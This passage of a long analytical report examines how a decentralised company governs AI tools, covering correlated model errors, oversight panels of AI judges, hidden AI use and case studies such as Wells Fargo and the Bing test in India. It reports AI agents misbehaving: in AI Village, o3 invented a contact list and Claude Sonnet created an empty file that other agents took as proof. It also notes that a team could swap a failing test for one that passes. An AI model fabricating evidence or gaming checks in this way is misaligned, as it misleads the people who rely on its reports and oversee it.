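When units share errors, the chance that at least one of the twenty is far too optimistic falls somewhat, but pooling their judgments also reduces the risk much less than it would if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of units would only lower the chance of a pooled mistake from 8.4 percent to 7.9 percent. Pooling is still much better than letting any single unit go ahead on its own, but the units may vote unanimously because they all share the same error.

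Units can also reduce the unilateralist's curse without talking to each other, by requiring a higher estimated value before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when initiatives are worth zero on average and vary in value about as much as the estimates err. With two deciders, each should act only on estimates above 0.54, and with four, only on estimates above 1. If all twenty units used a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one makes the bad connection would fall from 97 to 37 percent. Little would be lost on good ideas, because at least one unit would almost certainly still make a connection truly worth +1. This approach is difficult because each unit must know roughly how many others could act, and must reject some ideas that its own estimate favors.

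An even simpler rule lets one named unit, such as the one that runs the database, decide for everybody. The chance of a mistake is then 16 percent, which is higher than with pooling, but the units don't have to meet.

Giving several offices a veto creates the reverse problem. Suppose legal, privacy, security, compliance and risk offices can each block a deployment whose true value is +1, and each judges that value with the same independent errors as before. The chance that at least one office blocks it is 58 percent. A company that gives another office a veto after every incident will reject many good tools, even though every office acts in good faith.

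History provides the strongest reason to doubt the whole argument. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances began with people who ignored their peers, and that the past might not have gone better if people had followed the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, takes up this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past institutions were often so hostile to independent action that the curse brought the amount of it closer to the right level. The same reasoning suggests looking first at which way the company already leans. A lone enthusiast may correct a bias against new tools if most units refuse them, but is more likely to add to a bias in favor of AI if every manager is under pressure to show results from it.

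### One approval or two

If the group instead has someone review each deployment, it must decide how many approvals to require. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how an organization's structure combines the errors of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They compared hierarchies, in which a project must pass every level, with what they called polyarchies, in which any one decision maker can approve it. A company resembles a polyarchy when a team that one office has turned down can try another.

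Suppose each reviewer passes 80 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones, and the reviewers err independently.

| Rule | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 20% |
| Both of two must approve | 64% | 4% |
| Either of two may approve | 96% | 36% |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 10% |

Requiring a second approval stops more bad projects, but it also stops more good ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposals are good and 100 are bad, and two reviewers independently judge each one correctly 80% of the time. If both must approve, 576 good projects and 4 bad ones go ahead. If either may approve, 864 good projects and 36 bad ones do. Requiring both gives up 288 good projects to avoid 32 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad project loses more than nine times what a good one earns.

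Nine times is probably too high for the leave chatbot, since a wrong answer about holiday entitlement is simple to correct, but it could easily be too low for an agent that can pay out money. A company that applies one rule to everything will therefore get one of these wrong. The better rule also depends on how good the proposals are. If only half of them were good, requiring both approvals would be better once a bad project cost more than a good one earned.

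In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz added committees to the comparison and asked how large they should be and how much agreement they should require, given the cost of each extra evaluation. In the example, a committee of three that needs two votes passes 806 good projects and 10 bad ones. Leaving aside the cost of the third review, this committee does better than two reviewers, whether either or both must approve, when a bad project costs between 2.25 and 36 times what a good one earns. Most office uses of AI plausibly fall in that range. The insurance group could give one vote each to the unit, another unit that does similar work, and the risk office, so that nobody has a veto and someone who knows the work always takes part in the decision.

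A company that reserves the second approval for costly cases must know in advance which cases are costly, and a unit may be able to split one large use into several that each look small. A more basic problem is that reviewers seldom err independently. The second reviewer often reads the first one's summary, or both rely on the same vendor's test report. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, requiring both approvals passes 73 percent of good projects. It also passes 13 percent of bad ones, rather than the 4 percent in the table, though the company still pays for two reviews.

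### When different models make the same mistakes

The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, in which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Yet the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

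The number of independent judges that a panel is worth, for the purpose of averaging their verdicts, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. For these three models the answer is 1.41. An organization that has three leading models check a proposal, and takes comfort when they agree, has bought less than half of the extra assurance it might expect.

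Larger panels do not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority answer of 100 people as the standard. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and by the same formula, adding any number of similar models would not raise that figure above 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such case would be expected from independent judges. More sophisticated weighting of the votes closed at most 11 percent of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges.

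Better models seem to make this problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among people. Those were older models, but the results for newer ones give little reason to think the problem has gone away.

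Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how to read such numbers. Two students who both miss the hardest questions in an exam have not necessarily copied from each other. When they adjusted for the difficulty of each question in data that Kim and colleagues had used, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that all the models share can look like a hard question. OpenAI's models seemed almost unrelated when compared only with each other, but clearly related once other companies' models were added. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty using a separate group of weaker models, and Kohli used the amount of disagreement among people. Most of the dependence remained in both cases.

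The cause matters less to the insurance group than to researchers. If every available model misreads the same garage's handwriting, the units that depend on those models will fail together, however hard the handwriting is. But the cause does affect the remedy, because a second vendor helps when only one model has a quirk, while a person needs to read any document that every model misreads.

### One model for twenty units

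The risks described so far come from units deciding separately, but headquarters can also create risk by having every unit share a model. If it negotiates one contract for one well-tested model, it gets a better price and has only one system to understand, but all twenty units will fail at once if that model fails.

Suppose that in any quarter each model has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure, such as a bad update, and that different models fail independently. An average of one unit is hit per quarter under every arrangement, but the pattern of failures differs.

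| Models in use | Chance that more than three units fail | Chance that ten or more fail |
|---|---|---|
| One for all twenty units | 5% | 5% |
| Four, each serving five units | 19% | 1.4% |
| Twenty, one per unit | 1.6% | almost zero |

If the group has enough staff to take over the work of three units by hand, moving from one model to four makes it more likely that a given quarter will include a failure too large for them to cover. But that failure will usually affect five units instead of twenty, so it may be disruptive without being serious enough to involve the regulator.

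Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralized. Choosing AI models centrally should likewise raise the stakes of each choice, although their paper models the appointment of managers and doesn't measure this effect.

Units can reach the same result without any order from above, because each may pick the model that scores best. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision maker but leave the group worse off, because the errors then coincide. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, up to twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would have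 been rejected by all twenty. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the share was around 20 percent. If all the firms used one model, it must be 75 percent, since they would all interview the same people.

The natural remedy is to cap the number of units that any one model may serve. It makes sense for the center to set this cap, because no unit can see how many others rely on the same model. Based on the table, the cap could depend on how many units the group could run by hand. With at most three units per model, two models would have to fail in the same quarter to overwhelm the group, a 4.4 percent chance. But this would require seven models, and a six-person risk office would have to test and monitor all of them.

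Using a wider variety of models can also reduce accuracy. In the hiring simulation, firms collectively hired the best-rated applicants when each used a recent leading model, even though those models shared more errors than a random selection did. Hossain and colleagues found that a panel of eleven stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, compared with 1.41 for the three leading models. However, the larger panel's majority vote was right slightly less often, 91.5 percent of the time compared with 93.3 percent. A cap on models protects much better against outages and bad updates, which may well affect one vendor at a time, than against mistakes that all the vendors' models make on the same documents.

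### Systems that feed each other

The payments agent settles claims that the motor claims tool has sorted. Suppose the tool wrongly marks 200 of 10,000 claims as payable. If the agent runs on a different model and catches 90 percent of these errors, 20 wrong payments go out. If both run on the same model and the agent catches only 40 percent because it misreads the same estimates, 120 go out, even though each unit could truthfully report that it had tested its own system.

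Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure. They cite work by Barrak on a chain of agents in which one planned, one carried out the plan and one criticized the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

One reported case comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organizing an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to find the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with its name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, spending more than eight hours each, while people repeatedly told them the list wasn't real. Newer models may be harder to fool, but using agents from different developers did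 not prevent this failure, and a company's units share far more files than these agents did.

Several remedies apply where one system hands work to another. Units can replace free text with a fixed form, so that a missing incident date stops the process before another system fills in a guessed date. They can label which shared files a person has verified. Someone can also check the final payment against the original claim, which would catch errors that each step had passed along. Reid and colleagues rate fixed forms among the most valuable remedies, but a form will not catch a wrong figure entered in the right field.

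These measures also assume that somebody can impose them on both sides. Reid and colleagues treat a single organization as having full control over all its agents, and expect misaligned incentives mainly when several organizations are involved. That distinction is less clear in a company that leaves decisions to its units. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where their goals differ. If the payments unit tells its agent to settle claims quickly and the fraud unit tells its agent to hold suspicious ones, the company has a conflict between its own agents.

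The two units could settle this between themselves by agreeing which agent prevails and promising to warn each other before changing anything. That works when both units know they are connected, but twenty units have 190 possible pairs, and a unit that starts reading another's output may never mention it. The group can limit the damage from unknown connections by capping how much the payments agent may pay out in a day. The cap would contain the wrong payments but would not help customers whose claims the two systems had wrongly rejected.

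## Why units hide AI use and risks from the center

A daily cap on the payments agent works only if the insurance group's risk office knows the agent exists. Charging units for spillovers and limiting how many units rely on one model also require a fairly complete list of the AI systems the units run and what has gone wrong with them. Most of that information has to come from the units.

Managers sometimes hide a tool on purpose or give it a flattering label. But risks also go unreported because people soften bad news as they pass it up, or because the facts are scattered across offices that never compare them. A penalty for hiding a risk has no effect on people who don't know the risk exists.

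### From hiding to honest ignorance

*Deliberate concealment* is the simplest case. The manager of motor claims learns that two handlers use the sorting tool to draft rejection letters. She knows the risk office would want to review this, but she leaves it out of her quarterly return. When a unit exaggerates in cheap talk, the office has at least asked a question, but here it doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

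*Favorable classification* doesn't require a false statement. The manager could report the letters as "drafting support," which a junior reviewer clears in a day, rather than as "automated claims decisions," which go to a committee. The manager can defend the label because a handler signs every letter.

Something like this may have happened in California, where a 2023 law requires an inventory of the state's high-risk automated decision systems. CalMatters reported in 2025 that nearly 200 state bodies had responded to the inventory survey and none had reported such a system. Yet the prison system scored people on their likelihood of reoffending, and the unemployment agency had used software to score claims for fraud. The agencies may have believed their answers, perhaps because staff made the final decisions, but the law covers systems that "assist" human decisions as well as those that replace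 them.

*Softening* happens a little at a time. A handler says the tool wrongly rejects one in ten claims from small garages. Her team leader mentions "trouble with handwriting," the manager writes "minor accuracy issues," and the risk office sees a green light on a dashboard. If four people in a row each pass on 80 percent of the seriousness they heard, about 41 percent reaches headquarters. Headquarters could correct for this if everyone softened equally, but some managers are blunt, and the same correction would make their reports seem more serious than they are.

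*On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (Rosen and Tesser, 1970) named the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages." Career incentives seem to make it worse. *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (Read, 1962) found that the managers who most wanted promotion tended to give their superiors a less accurate picture of their problems, especially when they didn't trust those superiors.

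In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described *structural secrecy*, in which the division of labor hides a danger without anyone intending it. She studied the space shuttle that broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Vaughan concluded that NASA managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though many people thought they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Engineers had come to accept the damage one flight at a time, and each level of review passed a shorter summary to the next. In the insurance group, motor claims might know about the misread estimates, the complaints desk about angry garages, and the payments unit about odd refunds, while nobody knew that all three had the same cause.

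### When it pays to report

A unit that knows it has something to report will disclose it, if it cares only about its own costs, when

C < p × F

where C is the cost of going through review, p is the chance that the center would otherwise find out, and F is the penalty for having kept quiet. If review costs $60,000 and the chance of detection is 10 percent, the penalty must exceed $600,000. If the center makes review faster and the cost falls to $10,000, a penalty just above $100,000 is enough.

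Faster review alone may not achieve that, because the cost of review includes the risk of refusal. Suppose a tool is worth $200,000 to the unit, the office refuses one such tool in five, and the delay and paperwork cost $20,000. The expected cost of review is then $60,000, of which $40,000 comes from the risk of refusal. Even an instant review would leave that $40,000. To get the total down to $10,000, the office would also have to refuse less often, perhaps by offering the unit a safer version of the tool.

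Units gain the most from hiding the tools that the office is most likely to refuse. If the chance of refusal is 60 percent, the same tool has an expected review cost of $140,000, and the penalty would have to exceed $1.4 million to deter hiding. A company could register 90 percent of its AI tools and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

Few companies can impose penalties of that size on a manager. If losing her job would cost her $400,000, and she feels the unit's costs as her own, a 10 percent chance of detection is too low to make her accept a $60,000 review. It would have to exceed 15 percent. In Gary Becker's economic theory of crime (1968), an authority can save money on detection by raising the penalty, but only until the penalty reaches its ceiling.

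The manager's decision to hide a tool also depends on how likely she thinks it is to be found. Hidden tools often come to light because something went wrong, so a manager who is sure that her tool is safe will also expect nobody to find it. Overconfident managers are therefore the least likely to tell the risk office about their tools.

A unit that reports a tool it has hidden must go through the review and also face a penalty for hiding it, which gives it a strong reason to keep the tool hidden. An amnesty removes the penalty, but the unit then has the same choice it had originally, and if hiding the tool was worthwhile then, it still is. An amnesty should therefore work best just before a change that favors reporting, such as the start of a faster review or a new way of finding hidden tools.

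The drawback of an amnesty is that units may wait for the next one. If they think there is an even chance of one before the center catches them, the penalty needed in the first example doubles to $1.2 million. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, suggest avoiding this by charging people who report themselves slightly less than the penalty they could expect by staying silent. The charge must also leave room for the cost of the review. If the expected penalty is $90,000 and the review costs $60,000, the charge has to stay below $30,000.

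American pilots who break a rule by accident can report it to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days, and the aviation regulator will then normally waive the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI would protect a team that discovered an unapproved use and reported it promptly, but not a manager who had planned to avoid review.

**Random audits.** Suppose the six-person risk office audits six of the twenty units each year, and an audit finds a hidden tool half the time. This adds a 15 percent chance of detection, which raises the total from 10 to 23.5 percent and lowers the necessary penalty from $600,000 to about $255,000. But audits also take time from units with nothing to hide, and they would leave the office little time to review new tools. They can also make staff defensive and less willing to volunteer information.

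**Technical detection.** Network logs show traffic to outside AI services, and expense reports show subscriptions. If such checks raised the chance of detection to 50 percent, a penalty of $120,000 would be enough. But the checks miss AI features inside software the company has already approved, as well as new uses of an approved tool, such as the rejection letters. They also intrude on employees' privacy. And if handlers respond by photographing claims with their own phones, the company can no longer track the tool or the customers' data.

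These measures all influence people who are deciding whether to report. To learn what softened reports leave out, the risk office can talk directly to a few handlers and read some complaints in full. To counter structural secrecy, the organization needs someone whose job is to compare complaints, payments and incidents across units, with permission to see them all.

### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, an American bank, had all of these problems at once. To meet sales targets, employees of its retail division, the Community Bank, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank's independent directors published their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* in April 2017, after investigators interviewed 100 people and searched 35 million documents.

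The bank's managers were proud of its decentralized structure and had a saying, "run it like you own it." The Community Bank's risk officer answered mainly to the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, and only secondarily to risk managers at headquarters. According to the directors, Tolstedt disliked hearing bad news and resisted scrutiny from outside the division, and even her senior colleagues were often afraid to disagree with her.

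The board did not know how large the problem was. A report to its risk committee in May 2015 mentioned 230 firings but gave no overall total. The directors learned only in September 2016, when the bank settled with the authorities, that it had fired about 5,300 people over roughly five years. They also felt that Tolstedt had played the problem down in a presentation in October 2015.

Headquarters could have found out much earlier. In 2004 an internal investigator reported in a memo that cases of sales "gaming" had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year, and recommended reducing or dropping the sales goals. Human resources handled the firings, lawyers handled lawsuits, and auditors checked whether procedures for catching offenders worked. The directors found that these offices dealt with cases one by one and missed the pattern, which closely matches what Vaughan described.

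The chief executive, John Stumpf, had some of the numbers and found them reassuring. The bank fired only about 1 percent of the division's staff each year for such offenses, so he reasoned that nearly everyone else was behaving well. But the same figure could mean that the bank was catching only a small share of offenders. An AI risk office could easily misread a low count of reported incidents in the same way.

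The directors had an interest in concluding that managers had withheld information from the board, so their account of who knew what deserves some caution. But their central point gained support in 2023, when Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and admitted withholding figures on how many employees had lost their jobs over sales misconduct.

The bank responded by ending the sales goals and moving control staff from the divisions to headquarters. Ending the goals gave employees less to lose by reporting honestly, and moving the staff made concealment more likely to be detected.

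### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's headquarters received many warnings about its Chief Investment Office but let the unit explain them away. The office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its positions were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs the episode from internal emails, recorded calls and trading data.

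The unit hid losses by changing how it priced its contracts. Dealers quote a range of prices for them, and the traders had normally used the midpoint. From January 2012 they chose prices closer to whichever end of the range made their losses look smaller. By March 16 they were reporting losses of $161 million for the year, while one trader's spreadsheet showed losses of $593 million at midpoint prices. An internal review in May accepted the traders' prices, partly because they lay within the quoted range. The bank later restated its first-quarter results.

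The unit also changed how it measured risk. In January its trading pushed the whole bank over the limit for "value at risk," an estimate of how much the bank could lose on a bad day. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the limit. Days later the unit adopted a new model, which cut the unit's figure from $132 million to $66 million overnight. This brought the positions within the limit without making them any safer. An AI unit could similarly replace a test that its system fails with one that it passes.

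The center had other evidence:

- The unit breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012.
- In February another of the bank's risk measures implied a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year. A risk manager in the unit dismissed the result as "garbage."
- JPMorgan's investment bank valued the same kinds of contracts closer to the midpoint, so a comparison between two parts of the company would have exposed the gap.
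- Trading partners disputed the unit's prices, and the disputed sums reached $690 million.

More reporting would not have helped much here, because managers had become used to responding to breached limits by raising them. It is less certain how far individuals meant to deceive. American prosecutors charged two former employees but dropped the case in 2017 because they no longer believed they could rely on their main witness.

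Neither bank's failure involved AI, and people investigate organizations after disasters, so we can't use the two cases to estimate how often concealment occurs. They are useful because investigators had the power to obtain internal records, which outsiders almost never see for AI deployments.

### The Bing test in India

The best-known allegation that an AI deployment bypassed a safety board concerns Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot in its Bing search engine on users in India. The dispute is over whether the chatbot used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and whether a joint safety board had approved the test.

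Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies set up the process for this Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. Microsoft then did its own safety review of the product. It said GPT-4 had gone through the joint process but did not say when.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the allegation in a June 2024 New York Times story. He said he had been told that Microsoft began the test without the board's approval. He also said the board learned of it through reports of Bing behaving strangely and did nothing to stop a wider launch. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after approval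 by a "predecessor" to the safety board. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the board's processes dated from 2021, unless the body changed its name or form in between.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the test in a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Altman did not mention it at an OpenAI board meeting, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterward. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had largely ignored the matter. Madhyamam also reported that after the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

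Earlier reporting shows that at least one warning was missed. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) reports that a user complained on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022, that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* says the chatbot had told a user that she was "irrelevant and doomed," and that the customer service representative who replied didn't seem to know what the post was about. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of the product, said in February 2023 that nobody had complained in a year of testing. He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

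The complaint doesn't establish which model was running, because Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 using "earlier models." GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing's AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI's new GPT-4* reports Microsoft's acknowledgment that the Bing preview had used GPT-4 for five weeks by mid-March 2023, but this covers the public launch, not the Indian test. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft about inaccurate and bizarre answers, but that warning also concerned the launch.

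The various claims therefore have quite different support:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The joint review process existed from 2021 | Microsoft's own statement |
| Microsoft tested a chatbot in India in 2022, and users complained | Established by forum posts and Microsoft's statements |
| The test used GPT-4 | Denied by Microsoft in 2024, reportedly confirmed in 2026 |
| The test lacked the safety board's approval | Alleged by Kokotajlo and the New Yorker |
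| OpenAI advised against the test | Alleged by the New Yorker |
| The safety board learned of the test and did not stop the wider launch | Alleged by Kokotajlo, who did not say that he saw this himself |

The reported confirmation covers the use of GPT-4 but not the missing approval. It still removes Microsoft's original defense that the test used no OpenAI model, in which case it would not have needed the joint board's approval.

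In a recorded deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had wrongly told others that it didn't need one. An expert witness assumed this was true when he discussed a board's duties. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, not the Indian test.

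If the allegation is true, the people involved may not have planned to deceive anyone. A product team could have told itself that a limited trial was not a "release," which would be an example of favorable classification. The safety board was also a weaker center than a bank's headquarters because it sat between two companies, and neither could discipline the other's staff. The support desk that received the complaint apparently didn't know about the chatbot, so it could hardly have warned the board.

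### How common shadow AI is

*Shadow AI* is AI that people use for work without the approval or knowledge of those responsible for approving it. Surveys find a lot of it, though their questions differ. Gillespie and colleagues (2025) ran the largest, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Microsoft's British arm commissioned another in October 2025, and the security company BlackFog published one in January 2026.

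| Survey | Sample | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, from a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries | Hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own work | 57% |
| Microsoft UK | About 2,000 British employees | Ever using unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |
| Microsoft UK | The same employees | Using such tools every week | 51% |
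| BlackFog | 2,000 employees of British and American companies with more than 500 staff | Using AI tools that their employer had not approved | 49% |

The 57 percent figure counts people who hid their AI use, some of whom may have been using approved tools, perhaps to get credit for the work. The other surveys count people who used unapproved tools, even if they did so openly. Someone who once asked a chatbot to rephrase an email counts toward the 71 percent the same as someone who uploads customer files every day. Microsoft and BlackFog also sell products that companies might buy to deal with shadow AI. It seems reasonable to conclude that about half of employees at large British and American companies regularly use unapproved tools, but the surveys can't show how much of that use is risky.

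The reasons people give fit the reporting condition fairly well. In Microsoft's survey, 28 percent of those using unapproved tools said their employer offered no approved alternative. In BlackFog's survey, 60 percent of employees thought unapproved tools were worth the security risk if they helped meet a deadline. Senior executives were more willing than junior staff to put speed ahead of security, which is a problem for a company that relies on managers to report what their teams do.

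There is some evidence that shadow AI causes harm. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) covered 600 organizations that had suffered a breach, and one in five traced a breach to shadow AI. That share applies only to organizations that had a breach, not to all organizations.

### Gaps in government inventories

Governments have tried to solve the problem by requiring agencies to list their AI systems. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed these lists in *Artificial Intelligence: Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but fifteen of their lists had gaps or errors.

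Some of the errors overreported AI use. In 2024, the GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses on the Department of Homeland Security's list of AI uses was not AI. The department reviewed entries before adding them but did not check whether the systems were AI. An agency trying to hide something would be unlikely to list too much, so carelessness and confusion over definitions probably explain a good part of the problem.

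European lists have larger gaps. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organizations about their AI in 2024 and counted 433 systems, of which only 5 percent appeared in the public register of algorithms. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. In Britain, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that government bodies had published 33 records under the national transparency standard by January 2025, although the standard had been compulsory for central departments for about a year.

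The Dutch auditors could measure the gap because they had two lists to compare. The insurance group could estimate its own gap with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the units have registered 60 AI tools, and a separate search of network logs and invoices finds 40, of which 24 are on the register. The register includes 60 percent of the tools the search found. If it includes the same share of all tools, the group has about 100, with 76 on at least one list and 24 on neither. The true number is probably higher, because a manager who keeps a tool off the register is also likely to keep it out of the logs.

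## What studies of central and local authority have measured

Even with a complete register of its AI tools, the insurance group would have to decide who approves them. Researchers have measured how central and local authority perform in government purchasing, pollution control, hiring, computer security and banking. None of the studies below randomly assigned authority over AI deployment, so they apply to that choice only by analogy.

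### Approval by a slow monitor

The most direct evidence comes from the Pakistani province of Punjab. Each government office has a procurement officer who buys supplies such as paper, pens and cleaning products. Before the officer can pay a vendor, the local branch of the Accountant General's office must approve the paperwork, and it can delay payment by asking for more documents.

Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, worked with the provincial government to move some of this authority to the officers. They randomly divided about 600 officers in 26 districts into four groups:

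- **Autonomy.** Each officer received about $1,000 in cash, roughly a tenth of an average budget, to spend without prior approval. For other purchases, a checklist limited the documents the monitor could demand.
- **Bonuses.** Officers who got good value could earn between half a month's and two months' extra salary.
- **Both** autonomy and bonuses.
- **Neither.**

Auditors could still examine every purchase after the end of the financial year, including those made with cash.

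Officers with autonomy paid 8 to 9 percent less for the same goods. The researchers collected details of more than 20,000 purchases of 25 common items and found no sign that these officers bought worse or different goods. Bonuses alone lowered prices by about 3 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The effect of autonomy depended heavily on how quickly the monitor approved purchases. Unspent budgets lapse at the end of June, so a monitor who delays paperwork approves an unusually large share of purchases in that month. Autonomy made no difference to prices where the June share was below 22 percent, but it lowered them by as much as 15 to 20 percent where monitors were slowest. Bonuses, by contrast, lowered prices by about 6 percent under prompt monitors but had no effect where the June share exceeded 48 percent, presumably because an officer can do little about the price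 when her monitor controls the payment.

Bandiera and colleagues explain these results with a model in which officers and monitors can each be good or bad. A bad one may be corrupt, or merely slow. Here is the model with made-up prices, where $100 is the least a vendor would accept:

| | No monitor | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | $100 | $100 | $115 |
| Bad officer | $120 | $110 | $125 |

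A good monitor saves $10 when the officer is bad and nothing when the officer is good. A bad monitor raises the price in both cases. If half the officers are bad, the average price is $110 without monitors. Adding monitors, half of whom are also bad, raises it to $112.50. In this example, prior approval saves money only if fewer than a third of the monitors are bad. Monitors therefore have to be clearly better than the officers they monitor, because each extra person with a veto can also demand a bribe or cause a delay.

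Officers with autonomy also spent 16 percent more time on purchasing, which fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that people put in more effort when nobody can overrule them. They spent less time negotiating approvals, and cared less whether a vendor could offer credit or help with the monitor's office. Faster payment alone cannot explain the savings, because even if autonomy removed a six-month wait, vendors would have to have been charging 242 percent annual interest for the delay.

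The comparison between prompt and slow monitors is weaker evidence than the average effect. The researchers had not planned it in advance, and nobody had assigned monitors to districts at random, so the slow districts may have differed in other ways. The goods were also simple, with prices that anyone could compare. Every office in the study, with or without autonomy, had to enter its purchases in a new online system, and researchers made random visits to check the entries, so the experiment measured autonomy under unusually good record-keeping.

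Bandiera and colleagues checked whether autonomy made extremely high prices more common, even if it lowered the average price, and found no increase. But the officers had only $1,000 in cash, which limited how much they could lose on a bad purchase.

An honest AI risk office can still monitor badly, for example by delaying each of the units' requests by six weeks while almost never changing the outcome. The insurance group could check for this by recording how long each review took and whether it led to a refusal or a new safeguard.

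An organization can also try to improve a bad monitor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a system that assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent agencies recheck some of the readings. In the second year, auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their emissions.

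A unit that picks and pays a consultant to test its own AI tool creates the same conflict of interest. The insurance group could have the risk office choose and pay the consultant while the unit keeps the right to approve the tool.

### Who uses discretion well

The same four economists also studied Gujarat's pollution regulator, which normally chooses which plants to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that doubled the inspection rate for some plants but required the regulator to allocate the extra visits at random. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, the research network that supported the work, 481 plants received extra inspections and 479 did not.

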